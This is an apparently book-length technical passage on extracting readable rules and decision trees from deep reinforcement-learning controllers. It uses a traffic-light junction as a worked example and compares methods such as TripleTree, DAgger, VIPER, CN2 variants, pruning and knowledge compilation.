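Terra and colleagues designed a replacement that takes frequency into account. It gives each variable a level, such as low, medium or high, then groups similar records into clusters, separately for each action. Within each cluster, it keeps the most frequent combinations of levels until they cover a set share of the records, 70 per cent in most of the later experiments. The cluster's condition includes only the variables that have the same level in all the combinations kept. If the queue is always high but the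 left-turn detector varies, the condition is "the queue is high". A fixed template turns these conditions into sentences, joined by "or".

The program can also use the conditions as rules. Each condition gets a weight for each action it appears under, equal to the share of matching records in which the controller took that action. For a new state, the program adds up the matching conditions' weights for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one.

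The researchers tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, a lunar lander and a simulated mobile network with seven base stations and 10,000 users. In the network, each controller tilts an antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone. All the controllers were deep Q-networks. For each of the first three tasks, which are public, the researchers recorded at least 10,000 steps and ran the extracted rules for ten episodes per setting. The network simulation was too demanding to run for every setting.

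With two levels per variable, the new method was no more faithful overall than Hayes and Shah's on the two tasks where both produced explanations. On the lunar lander, it needed an average of 24.4 conditions, compared with 56.9 for Hayes and Shah's, but agreed with the network in 41.4 per cent of records, compared with 42.8 per cent. On the antenna task, it agreed with the network in 72.6 per cent of records, compared with 72.0 per cent. Its main advantage was that it also produced explanations for the other two tasks, where Hayes and Shah's method produced none.

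The comparison of thresholds gave clearer results. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for medians and the second for small trees. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how often a predicted action is correct with how many of its actual uses the rules predict. Rules that never predict a rare action can have high fidelity but will have a low F1. Length is the number of conditions, and a duplicated condition is one that appears under more than one action. The return is a percentage of the largest absolute value in that task. Higher is better, so −77 is better than −90.

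| Task | Fidelity (%) | F1 | Duplicated conditions | Length | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 72.4 / 74.0 | 72.0 / 72.7 | 5.0 / 2.7 | 16.1 / 11.0 | 20.1 / 14.7 |
| Lunar lander | 33.8 / 49.0 | 22.3 / 35.5 | 1.8 / 2.9 | 24.5 / 24.4 | −35.1 / −35.3 |
| Mountain Car | 68.3 / 81.8 | 48.0 / 59.9 | 2.4 / 2.7 | 7.3 / 7.9 | −89.7 / −76.8 |
| Antenna tilt | 67.1 / 78.2 | 49.0 / 55.8 | 4.1 / 3.2 | 19.7 / 16.0 | – |

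Tree thresholds gave higher fidelity and F1 on all four tasks. The gain on CartPole was small, and the rules with median thresholds kept the pole up longer. However, both sets of rules performed poorly on CartPole and on the lunar lander. Terra and colleagues attribute this to a few critical states in which a wrong action ruins the episode.

They then used tree thresholds throughout and varied the number of levels per variable. The results are averages over all the tasks, except for the return, which is averaged over only the three public ones.

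| Levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (%) | 74.7 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| F1 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| Duplicated conditions | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Length | 14.8 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| States without a matching condition (%) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Return | −39.1 | −36.6 | −29.0 | −32.5 | −34.7 | −36.7 |

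F1 increased most when the number of levels went from two to three. In Mountain Car, rules with two levels had a fidelity of 87.9 per cent, but their average recall across the three actions was only 62.7 per cent. This is about what we would expect if the rules reproduced two actions well and almost never chose the third. With five levels, average recall rose to 91.6 per cent and F1 rose from 60.9 to 86.9.

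Beyond five levels, fidelity fell slightly, probably because finer levels spread the same records over more combinations. The summariser then drops more combinations as infrequent, which leaves more states without a matching condition. The ceiling is unlikely to be the reason, because a tree allowed another leaf normally keeps its existing thresholds and adds one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the same conflict between detail and data in general terms. A more detailed description can express more, but it leaves fewer observations of each state, which makes estimates of the controller's behaviour there less reliable.

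Terra and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds after extracting the rules. One procedure fits a small tree to the records that match a duplicated condition, then moves the nearest existing threshold to the tree's split value. With five levels on Mountain Car, this cut duplicated conditions from 1.9 to 0.9 and raised F1 from 87.0 to 87.7. The other procedure tries higher and lower values for each threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1. It raised F1 to 88.9 but increased duplicated conditions to 3.5 and total conditions from 15.7 to 18.7. An engineer has to decide whether closer agreement is worth a longer and more ambiguous explanation.

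On the antenna task, the rules that agreed most often with the network did not earn the highest return. Rules with six levels, adjusted for F1, agreed with the network in 80.2 per cent of records and earned 91 per cent of its return. Rules with one median threshold per variable, adjusted to reduce duplicates, agreed with the network in only 70.4 per cent of records but earned 98 per cent of its return.

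### Learning regions from behaviour: TripleTree

A tree can also divide the whole state space at once instead of setting thresholds for each variable separately. An ordinary tree bases its splits only on the actions. In the example with 100 records, it separates queues of up to five cars from longer ones and then stops, because each region has a single action. But an empty road and a full turning lane are very different situations, even if the controller keeps the phase in both.

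*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) builds a tree that takes such differences into account. It needs the records in their original order, with the rewards. For each record, it computes the *value*, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from that moment on, and the *change of state*, which is the next state minus the current one. A region is good if the action, the value and the change of state all vary little within it.

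To choose a split, the program first measures how mixed the records are in each respect. For discrete actions it uses the Gini impurity, and for values it uses the variance. For the change of state, it adds up the variances of all the variables, scaled so that those with large numbers don't dominate. The gain from a split is the impurity of the group before the split minus the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by size. The program then combines the three gains into one score:

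score = w₁ × G(action)/I(action) + w₂ × G(value)/I(value) + w₃ × G(change)/I(change)

Here G is the gain and I is the impurity of all the records before any splits. Dividing by I puts the three parts on a common scale. The engineer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 produce a tree that describes only the policy, while weights of 0, 1 and 0 produce one that predicts how well things will go. At each step, the program splits the leaf with the largest product of weighted impurity and number of records. It stops when the tree reaches a set number of leaves.

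For example, suppose that w₃ is 0 and that the value is −10 in all records with up to three cars and −30 in all the others. A threshold at six cars removes all the action impurity and 44 per cent of the value impurity, while a threshold at four removes all the value impurity and 44 per cent of the action impurity. Which threshold comes first therefore depends on whether w₁ or w₂ is larger. The second split uses the other threshold, giving three regions: keep with a value of −10, keep with a value of −30, and switch.

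Bewley and Lawry first tested the method on a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end. The state was the car's position and speed, and the controller could accelerate in either direction. They tried four reward schemes and grew trees with up to 200 leaves. Trees grown with equal weights eventually predicted the actions almost as well as trees grown only to predict actions, but they needed more leaves. They lost more accuracy in predicting value. Bewley and Lawry chose weights of 0.2 for the action, 0.6 for the value and 0.2 for the change of state as a good compromise for this task.

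In the first scheme, the car earned 1.5 for hitting the left wall, 0 for hitting the right wall, and an additional reward for its speed. In one small region of the resulting map, the car accelerated to the right, although the policy did the opposite in the surrounding states. A crash into the right wall was already unavoidable there, so accelerating earned extra reward for speed before the crash. A rule that gave only the position, speed and action would not have explained this.

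They also applied the method to a lunar lander with eight state variables and a continuous action, using 100,000 records. The final tree had 450 leaves, too many to read as a list of rules, so they projected the regions onto charts of two variables at a time. The task is symmetrical, but the controller had higher values when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider curve and sometimes missed the landing zone, and then had to shuffle sideways along the ground. The controller was among the best available for the task, and its high return did not reveal this fault.

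TripleTree places thresholds within regions, so it can divide one part of the state space finely without dividing the rest further, whereas a grid applies every threshold everywhere. The drawback is that a word like "fast" might mean one speed near the wall and another in the middle of the road, which makes the rules harder to discuss.

### Thresholds that fit and thresholds that mean something

The threshold that best separates the actions may mean nothing to the people who use the rules. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a tree that divides cases into "sugar_high" and "sugar_low" at an arbitrary value. The names sound medical, but a doctor may use a different threshold, in which case a rule that describes the policy correctly would still mislead its reader.

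Terra and colleagues describe a similar conflict for the mobile network. An expert might call signal quality "high" when it exceeds 13 decibels, while a threshold of 10 separates the recorded actions better. The controller's reward also includes a bonus for signal quality above 13. Moving the threshold to 10 could make the rules more faithful, but the operator could no longer tell from "high" whether the users have the quality that earns the bonus.

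Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to combine the benefits of both approaches in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also work on mobile networks, and argue that rules fitted to hundreds of raw measurements are often too long and fragmented for operators to understand. Experts first use telecom specifications to define a few named concepts and list the measurements that belong to each. A program then learns from the original controller's outputs how to turn each concept's measurements into a number between 0 and 1.

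For the task of handing a phone from one cell to another, this reduced 19 types of measurement to five concepts, such as the signal quality and load of the target cell. Rules based on these concepts earned 87 per cent of the original controller's return. On a second task, dividing capacity between services, formulas based on four concepts earned 78 per cent.

The names are only partly reliable, though. The program can use only the load measurements to compute "target cell load", which prevents gross errors. But it sets the scale and weights to reproduce the controller's behaviour, so a learned load of 0.7 need not match what an operator would call 70 per cent. Before relying on the name, an operator should compare the learned number with the actual load.

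A simpler solution is to keep both thresholds. At the junction with 100 records, the engineer can set one at four cars, because the turning lane is then full, and the other at six, because the controller changes its action there. The ceiling stays at 100 per cent, and the rules show that the controller keeps the phase when the lane is full and switches only when six cars are waiting, which neither threshold would show alone. The engineer can then ask whether the two extra cars would block the through lane.

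Doing this for every variable would make the number of regions grow too quickly. It makes most sense where the two thresholds are far apart and the difference would matter on the road. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also recommend storing the original observations before dividing them into levels, so that engineers can change the predicates later without running the controller again.

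## Recording the controller's decisions and fitting rules to them

Once the state description is settled, the engineer can run the controller in a simulator and record the state and the phase at every decision. The table shows 20 such records from the toy junction. N stands for a waiting north–south car, L for a waiting car turning left, and E for a waiting car going straight east or west.

| N | L | Records with E = 0 | Records with E = 1 | Phase |
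|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | EW |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | EWL |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | NS |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | NS |

Only two records show a left-turning car getting a green light. Many rule learners need more than two records to form a rule, because two could easily be a fluke. If the minimum is three, the best rules the learner can produce are "if N = 1, give NS green; otherwise give EW green". These rules match the network's decisions in 18 of the 20 records, a fidelity of 90 per cent.

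The fidelity of the faulty rules that kept left-turning drivers waiting forever falls sharply if the rules control the lights. The network serves left-turning cars promptly, so L is seldom 1 when it controls the lights. Under the extracted rules, L stays at 1 after the first such car arrives, and every later decision with N = 0 is wrong. If N is 0 in half of the decisions, fidelity drops to about 50 per cent.

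The problem is worse when the state includes queue lengths. If the left-turn queue never exceeds three cars under the network's control, the records contain no examples of longer queues. Under the extracted rules, the queue might reach fifteen cars, and the rules would still output a phase even though no recorded decision covers that state.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how quickly such errors can build up. If a copy differs from the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T decisions. The first mistake can happen at any decision, and it may lead to unfamiliar states where all the remaining decisions are wrong too. A 5,400-second simulation with a decision every 10 seconds has 540 decisions. At an error rate of 0.1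 per cent, the copy would make about half a mistake per run if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, but the upper bound, T²ε, is 292.

More records of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. Recording extra laps did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, they trained a program to copy a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position the planning program had never been in.

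### DAgger: recording the states that the rules reach

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". For rule extraction, it works as follows:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first set of rules.
2. Run the rules in place of the network and record the states they reach.
3. Feed each of those states to the network and record the action it outputs, whatever the rules did there.
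4. Add these records to all the earlier ones and fit a new set of rules.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the version that does best in test runs.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as behavioural cloning with an added loop for collecting data. Behavioural cloning alone fits a model once to an expert's recorded actions. The loop suits rule extraction well because a network can label thousands of states in seconds, a task that would soon tire a human expert.

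At the toy junction, suppose the faulty rules make 20 decisions after the first left-turning car arrives, ten with N = 1 and ten with N = 0. The network outputs EWL for all ten with N = 0. The combined records then contain twelve examples of a green light for left turns, and the learner can add the missing rule.

In the racing game, DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 records per round. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. In the Mario game, the program eventually learned to get unstuck. Letting the expert make some of the decisions in the early rounds helped, because it kept the records from filling up with Mario standing at the same obstacle. Mario covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage when the expert's share of decisions halved every round, compared with 2,980 when the expert controlled only the first round. A full stage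 was about 4,250 long.

DAgger also has a better guarantee. The copy earns at most about uTε less total reward than the expert, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the successive copies visit, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². But if one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound proportional to T² again.

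To use this method, the engineer must be able to run faulty rules safely, which for traffic lights means in a simulator, and must have access to the network to label new states. A city that has only the log files from its junctions therefore cannot use it.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some hardly matter and others are disastrous. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the network's Q-values to tell them apart. Their method, VIPER, follows the DAgger loop but gives each recorded state a weight:

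weight(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the network keeps choosing the actions. For a network that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values in s.

Suppose the Q-values in one state are −12 for NS, −13 for EW and −13 for EWL. The weight is 1, since the worst choice is only slightly worse than the best. In another state, a long left-turn queue blocks the through lane, and the Q-values are −42, −40 and −12. The weight is 30. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the records with probabilities proportional to these weights, so the second state is 30 times as likely to be drawn as the first.

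If the two left-turn records in the table had a weight of 10 and the other 18 a weight of 1, a new sample of 20 would contain about ten left-turn records on average, enough to meet the minimum of three. But the copies add no new evidence, so if the original two records were a fluke, VIPER would still fit a rule to them.

The weights are based on the difference between V(s) and the Q-value of the action the rules choose in state s. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these differences over a run of the rules equals the return lost by using the rules instead of the network. VIPER has to set the weights before it knows which actions the tree will choose, so it uses the worst action in each state instead. This can exaggerate a state's importance. If the Q-values are −12, −12.1 and −42, the weight is 30, although confusing the first two actions lowers the expected return by only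 0.1.

Bastani and colleagues use an example, essentially a corridor, to show how far fidelity and return can diverge. The main prize is behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. Always going left matches this policy everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while always going right differs from it almost everywhere and earns nearly as much.

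On the video game Pong, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger for the same return. The state was a short list of positions and speeds, and the highest possible return was 21. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each return, counting both tests and leaves.

| Return | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For a version of the cart-and-pole task, a decision tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect return. The controller for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, was much harder to describe. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The mathematical guarantees also weaken in practice, because DAgger's proof requires a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees.

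Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees so that they could prove facts about them. For a simplified Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that never lost in testing. A logic solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. After they added one test at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the new version never loses. The original network did not fail from that position, so extraction had introduced the fault. A proof about an extracted tree therefore covers the controller in use only if the tree has replaced the network.

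*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several controllers acting at once, which is the situation of neighbouring junctions.

### Growing a tree with CART

VIPER does the fitting with CART (classification and regression trees), a standard program from 1984. CART tries every available test and keeps the one that leaves the records least mixed, usually as measured by the Gini impurity. The 20 records contain 10 with NS, 8 with EW and 2 with EWL, so their impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.58. For each test, the table shows the impurities of the two resulting groups and their weighted average.

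| Test | Group with value 0 | Group with value 1 | Impurities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 8 EW, 2 EWL | 10 NS | 0.32 and 0 | 0.16 |
| L | 8 NS, 8 EW | 2 NS, 2 EWL | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 5 NS, 3 EW, 1 EWL | 5 NS, 5 EW, 1 EWL | 0.57 and 0.58 | 0.57 |

Splitting on N reduces the impurity by far the most. All the records with N = 1 have the same phase, so that branch ends in a leaf. In the other branch, testing L separates the eight EW records from the two EWL records and brings the impurity to zero. The result is the tree given at the start, which has three leaves and doesn't test E.

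If each leaf must hold at least three records, CART cannot split on L. It can still split on E, which lowers the impurity of that branch from 0.32 to 0.317. The gain comes from a chance difference in the records, and both new leaves give EW green. Extracted trees commonly contain tests like this one, which don't affect the decision.

CART chooses each test by how much that test alone lowers the impurity, ignoring any tests that could follow. Suppose a controller extends the green light if exactly one of two detectors is occupied, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing either detector gives two groups, each with an even mix of the two actions, so neither test lowers the impurity. A program that splits only when impurity falls stops immediately and is right half the time, although a tree with four leaves would always be right. Vos and Verwer note that trees grown greedily like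 this can perform arbitrarily badly.

### CN2 with sets of equally good actions

CN2, a rule learner from 1989, builds a decision list one rule at a time. It starts with an empty condition, adds tests one by one, and keeps a few of the best candidates at each stage. When it has found the best rule, it sets aside the records that the rule covers and starts again on the rest. A common way to score a candidate is

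score = share of records covered × (accuracy on those records − share of all records with that action)

The rule "if N = 0, give EW green" covers half of the 20 records with an accuracy of 80 per cent. Since 40 per cent of all records have the phase EW, the rule's score is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.20. Adding "and L = 0" reduces the coverage to 40 per cent but raises the accuracy to 100 per cent, which gives the longer rule a better score of 0.4 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.24.

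Ordinary CN2 assumes that each record has one correct action. But at an empty junction every phase is equally good, so the network's choice is more or less arbitrary, and reproducing such choices takes extra rules. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) therefore attaches a set of good actions to each record. A rule counts as correct if its action is in the set, and the rest of the score is unchanged.

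They demonstrate the effect on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where the controller has to reach the top right corner and avoid a patch of mud near the middle. From most cells, going up and going right are equally good. The rule "if you are not in the last column, go right" covers 380 cells. Ignoring the mud, it is correct in all 380 if both good actions count, but in only about 200 if a coin toss picks one good action for each cell. Ordinary CN2 divided the grid into several sectors with different actions. The new version needed two rules: go right until the last column, then go up.

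Coppens and colleagues count an action as good enough if its probability is at least 90 per cent of the highest probability. With probabilities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, the threshold is 0.432, so the first two actions qualify. They suggest applying the same formula directly to Q-values, but this fails when the Q-values are negative, as they are when the reward is a penalty for delay. If the best Q-value is −10, the threshold is −9, and not even the best action reaches it. Their other suggestion, converting the Q-values to probabilities first, avoids this problem.

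The two grid rules give a good route, but because of ties the network may take a different one, so anyone using them to predict its next move would often be wrong. The rules suit a reader who wants to know what good behaviour looks like. An engineer investigating a particular network also needs its actual choices in the records.

The two short rules also lead the agent straight through the mud. Coppens and colleagues fix such faults in a second phase. They run the network again, record the states where the rules give a different action, and assign each one to the rule responsible. They then add some states where that rule gave the right action and search for more detailed versions of it. On the grid, this produced seven rules that avoid the mud. The network controls the agent throughout, so unlike DAgger, this phase doesn't record the states that faulty rules would lead to.

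A harder test used a Mario game. The state described the 100 squares around Mario, each with 24 possible contents, and the researchers recorded 50 runs. The first phase produced ten rules, seven of them for jumping. Jumping was usually the correct action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the rules performed poorly. After the second phase, the rules' return over 50 runs was similar to the network's, but they were harder to read. One of the new rules has seven conditions, four of them negative, such as "the square does not contain a blue coin".

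### Boolean decision rules

A decision list has to be read in order. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an "or-of-ands", which lists alternative conditions for one action, such as "turn if there is lava ahead, or if there is a wall ahead and the left is empty". Each alternative is enough on its own, so their order doesn't matter. The learning program balances accuracy against simplicity when it chooses the alternatives.

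The program can only separate two classes, so McCarthy and colleagues ran it in two stages, first to distinguish moving forward from turning and then to distinguish left turns from right turns. The controller was a deep Q-network that had to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid without stepping into lava. It succeeded in 97 per cent of runs. The rules used a hand-made description of a block of six squares in front of the controller, each marked as lava, wall, goal or empty, rather than the image that the network received.

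From 1,500 runs, the program learned rules for when the controller moves forward or turns, and for whether it turns left or right. The first set was correct in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 84 per cent. The controller turned 99 per cent of the time when there was lava ahead, but only 58 per cent of the time when there was a wall ahead. In the other 42 per cent, it tried to walk into the wall. A few failed runs may account for many of these cases, because a controller that is stuck against a wall adds another record at every step.

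The exceptions to the lava rule make up only 1 per cent of the cases, but they matter most because each one is a step into the lava that ends the run. Someone who assumed that the controller always follows "turn if there is lava ahead" would overlook its worst fault. McCarthy and colleagues suggest enforcing such rules as constraints on the network, which would guard against these failures.

### Learning small trees without a teacher

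All of these methods try to copy a network, which can be a poor use of a small tree. The network may steer the system into complicated situations that it handles well but that a tree acting differently may never reach. Any tests used to copy the network in those situations are then wasted. Vos and Verwer found that VIPER's small trees performed significantly worse than trees optimised directly for return, and they attribute the difference to this waste. In 8 of their 13 problems, a directly optimised tree with seven tests came close to the best possible policy of any size.

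*SPOT*, the faster method by Xiong and colleagues, improves a tree in rounds. It first calculates how often the current tree visits each state and the expected return from that state. It then searches for a tree whose actions lead to the best immediate rewards and next states, giving more weight to the states that the current tree visits often. At the end, it keeps the best tree from any round. The search within each round is exact, but the final tree is guaranteed to be optimal only if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy.

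The table compares trees with three layers of tests after an hour of computing. Returns are normalised. The last column shows SPOT with a "warm start", where it starts from a tree that Vos and Verwer's method found in five minutes.

| Problem | States | Vos and Verwer | SPOT | SPOT, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| Wireless network, version 0 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
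| Firewire connection | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network, version 1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The warm start helped greatly on the Firewire problem but hurt on the tiger problem, so it makes sense to run the method both with and without it and keep the better tree.

In the tiger problem, a tiger chases a randomly moving antelope around a 5-by-5 grid. Eight rules cover all 625 states. Xiong and colleagues explain some of them as a pursuit strategy, in which the tiger moves up when it is below its prey and down when it is above it. But the test they give compares the tiger's height with a fixed threshold of 0.4, so the antelope could be above or below the tiger. Readers who already have a sensible strategy in mind can easily over-interpret even a short rule.

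SPOT needs the probability of every transition, which is rarely available for real traffic. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) instead grows a tree by trial and error. Each leaf stores Q-values for the actions, along with estimates of what those values would be after various possible splits. The program splits a leaf only if the expected gain in return, weighted by how often the controller reaches that leaf, exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly between splits and returns to its starting value after each one. On a robot navigation task, the trees were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method and earned more reward.

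*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a controller by trial and error, but uses weighted rules instead of the tree. Each action has its own rules, and its Q-value is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply. The controller takes the action with the highest Q-value. During training, the program repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, adds the most useful new one it can find, and recalculates all the weights.

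With ten rules, the method roughly matched a deep Q-network on several small problems. On Mountain Car, its average return was −147.7, compared with −147.5 for the network. It did much worse on a taxi problem, where the controller has to collect and deliver passengers. The rules scored −21.5, compared with 3.3 for the network and 10.6 for a plain table of Q-values. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules. The plain table matched or beat the rules on five of the seven problems, so these experiments don't show how the method would perform on problems with too many states for a table.

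Weighted rules are also harder to read than they look, because a single weight means little until the reader has added up the rules for every action. In the card game blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of standing if the player's hand is worth at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 if the hand is worth at most 20 and the dealer shows a 9 or higher. A player with 20 against a 9 meets both conditions, so the two weights sum to −0.189. If the player has no ace, the controller still stands on these rules even though the sum is negative, because a third rule subtracts 0.769 from the value of drawing another card.

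### Shortening a tree by testing each cut

An engineer who already has a large tree can try to shorten it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate trained networks. Some cuts do not change the policy. If two neighbouring leaves give the same action, as they did after the useless test of E, the program replaces the test and both leaves with a single leaf.

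For further cuts, Ringer and Tokic assume that rarely used parts of the tree tend to matter less. Their main method works in a loop:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes and merge any neighbouring leaves with the same action.
3. Run the shortened tree and measure its return.
4. If the return is high enough, keep the cut and count the visits again. If not, undo it, divide the batch in half and try each half separately.
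5. When no new cuts succeed, retry the ones that failed earlier, and stop when none of them succeeds either.

The acceptance test in step 4 has three parts. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200 and the engineer allows a loss of 10 per cent of that, or 20 points, per cut. The engineer also sets a floor, say 120, below which the return must never fall. Finally, there is a ceiling of 180, the original return minus one permitted loss, on what the test can demand. In symbols,

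minimum return = min(max(previous return − 20, 120), 180)

If the previous tree earned 170, the next must earn at least 150. If it earned 130, the next must earn at least 120, which is the floor. If it earned 230 because of a lucky set of runs, the next still needs only 180. Small losses can add up, though. Successive trees could earn 200, 180, 160, 140 and 120, passing the test every time but losing 40 per cent of the return overall.

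The table shows selected steps for a lunar lander with continuous controls. The original network earned an average of 262.

| Leaves | Average return | Spread | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 120 | 154.6 | ± 146.3 | 59% |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | ± 157.2 | 64% |
| 30 | 182.1 | ± 135.5 | 69% |

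The tree with 30 leaves did better than the one with 120, and it is easier to read. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fitted the records too closely. But the spreads are very large, and removing a single leaf took the average from 206.4 to 168.2. If individual runs vary by about 130 points, an average over ten runs is typically off by about 41 points, and an average over 100 runs by 13. Some of the differences in the table could therefore be due to chance. The acceptance test is also more likely to accept trees that had lucky runs, so an engineer should measure the final tree again on new runs.

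For the harder tasks, most of the loss in performance came before any pruning. The first tree for a two-legged walking robot scored 1,815, compared with 3,917 for its network, and the first tree for Half Cheetah scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its network. On most tasks, the method based on visits and returns did better than limiting the depth of the tree or cutting branches whose records were nearly all alike.

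The main danger is that the program will remove a branch needed only in rare emergencies. If a branch handles an event that happens in one run out of a thousand, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 test runs will never use it. Removing the branch then doesn't change the return, so it looks worthless. Ringer and Tokic keep a record of every accepted cut, so an engineer can look for such a branch among the deletions and put it back.

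## Compiling a traffic light controller into a formula that can be queried

*Knowledge compilation*, a technique from logic, keeps every decision in the records, including rarely used ones. Pruning deletes those, and most rule learners lose some of them because they accept a few errors in exchange for shorter rules. To compile the records, a program turns them into one large formula and rewrites it so that its solutions are easy to count. An engineer can use the counts to answer questions such as "how likely is east–west green when a car is waiting on the east road?"

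Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues applied this technique to traffic signals in 2020, using the framework from *Modeling Blackbox Agent Behaviour via Knowledge Compilation*, a workshop paper that Muise and several of the same researchers presented that year. Most earlier attempts to explain traffic models had used SHAP, which scores each input by how much it contributes to the output. A SHAP score can show that a detector matters, but not which combinations of readings lead to a particular phase.

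The method needs only the records. A city that has only log files, and so can't use DAgger or VIPER, could compile the logs into a formula. The same procedure would work for a human operator's recorded decisions.

### The simulated junction

The researchers built a four-way junction in the traffic simulator SUMO. Each incoming road is 750 metres long. Its leftmost lane, for left turns, forms one movement, and the three lanes for straight traffic form another, making eight movements in all. Each movement has ten cells, each with one bit for whether any car is present. The cells get longer with distance from the lights. The nearest is 7 metres long, enough for one car. The farthest is 350 metres long, and its bit is the same whether the cell holds one car or fifty.

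The controller chooses among four phases. NS and EW serve straight traffic, and NSL and EWL serve left turns. A phase lasts 10 seconds, after which the controller chooses again. It can repeat a phase any number of times, but changing phases requires 4 seconds of yellow light.

The simulator adds up the waiting time of every car so far, meaning the time each has spent below a certain speed, and the reward is the previous total minus the new one. If the total rises from 900 to 960 seconds between two decisions, the reward is −60. Since a car's waiting time can't shrink, the best possible reward is 0. The rewards in a run add up to minus the total waiting time, so without discounting, the policy with the highest return is the one that keeps cars waiting least.

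The controller is a deep Q-network with one input per bit and one output per phase. It trained for 100 simulated runs of 5,400 seconds each, with traffic that varied at random on each road. In run e, it picked a random phase with probability 1 − e/100, which fell from almost 1 in the first run to 0 in the last.

The researchers trained seven such controllers, which differ in how many of the ten cells they observe. Agent 1 observes only the cell nearest to the lights in each movement, so it has 8 bits and 256 possible states. Agent 7 observes the nearest seven cells, which cover the first 100 metres, so it has 56 bits and about 72 million billion possible states. After training, the researchers ran each controller for another 100 simulations and recorded every state and phase. A decision takes 10 seconds if the phase stays the same and 14 if it changes, so each controller produced between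 about 38,500 and 54,000 records.

### From records to one formula

The toy junction has only eight states, so it can be compiled by hand. Suppose the records contain every state at least once. The program writes each record as facts joined by "and", such as "not N, and E, and L, and EWL", then joins all the records with "or". The resulting formula is true for exactly the combinations of state and phase in the records. This "or of ands" is called disjunctive normal form, or DNF.

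The records form an "or of ands", but the compilers take an "and of ors", called conjunctive normal form (CNF), as input. Converting the formula by multiplying out can make it enormous. Two records with two facts each, "(A and B) or (C and D)", turn into four clauses: "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". Eight records with four facts each would give up to 4⁸ = 65,536 clauses before simplification. Practical translations avoid this by adding helper variables, such as one that stands for each whole record.

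Compilers such as DSHARP then work by splitting on one variable at a time. At the toy junction, a compiler might start with N. If N is true, the phase is always NS, and the records contain all four combinations of E and L. If N is false, both values of E occur with either phase, and L decides between EWL and EW. The compiled formula has two branches, joined by "or":

- N and NS and (E or not E) and (L or not L)
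- not N and (E or not E) and [(L and EWL) or (not L and EW)]

A phase name here also means the other phases are false. The eight records reduce to two lines, which contain the same three rules as the decision tree.

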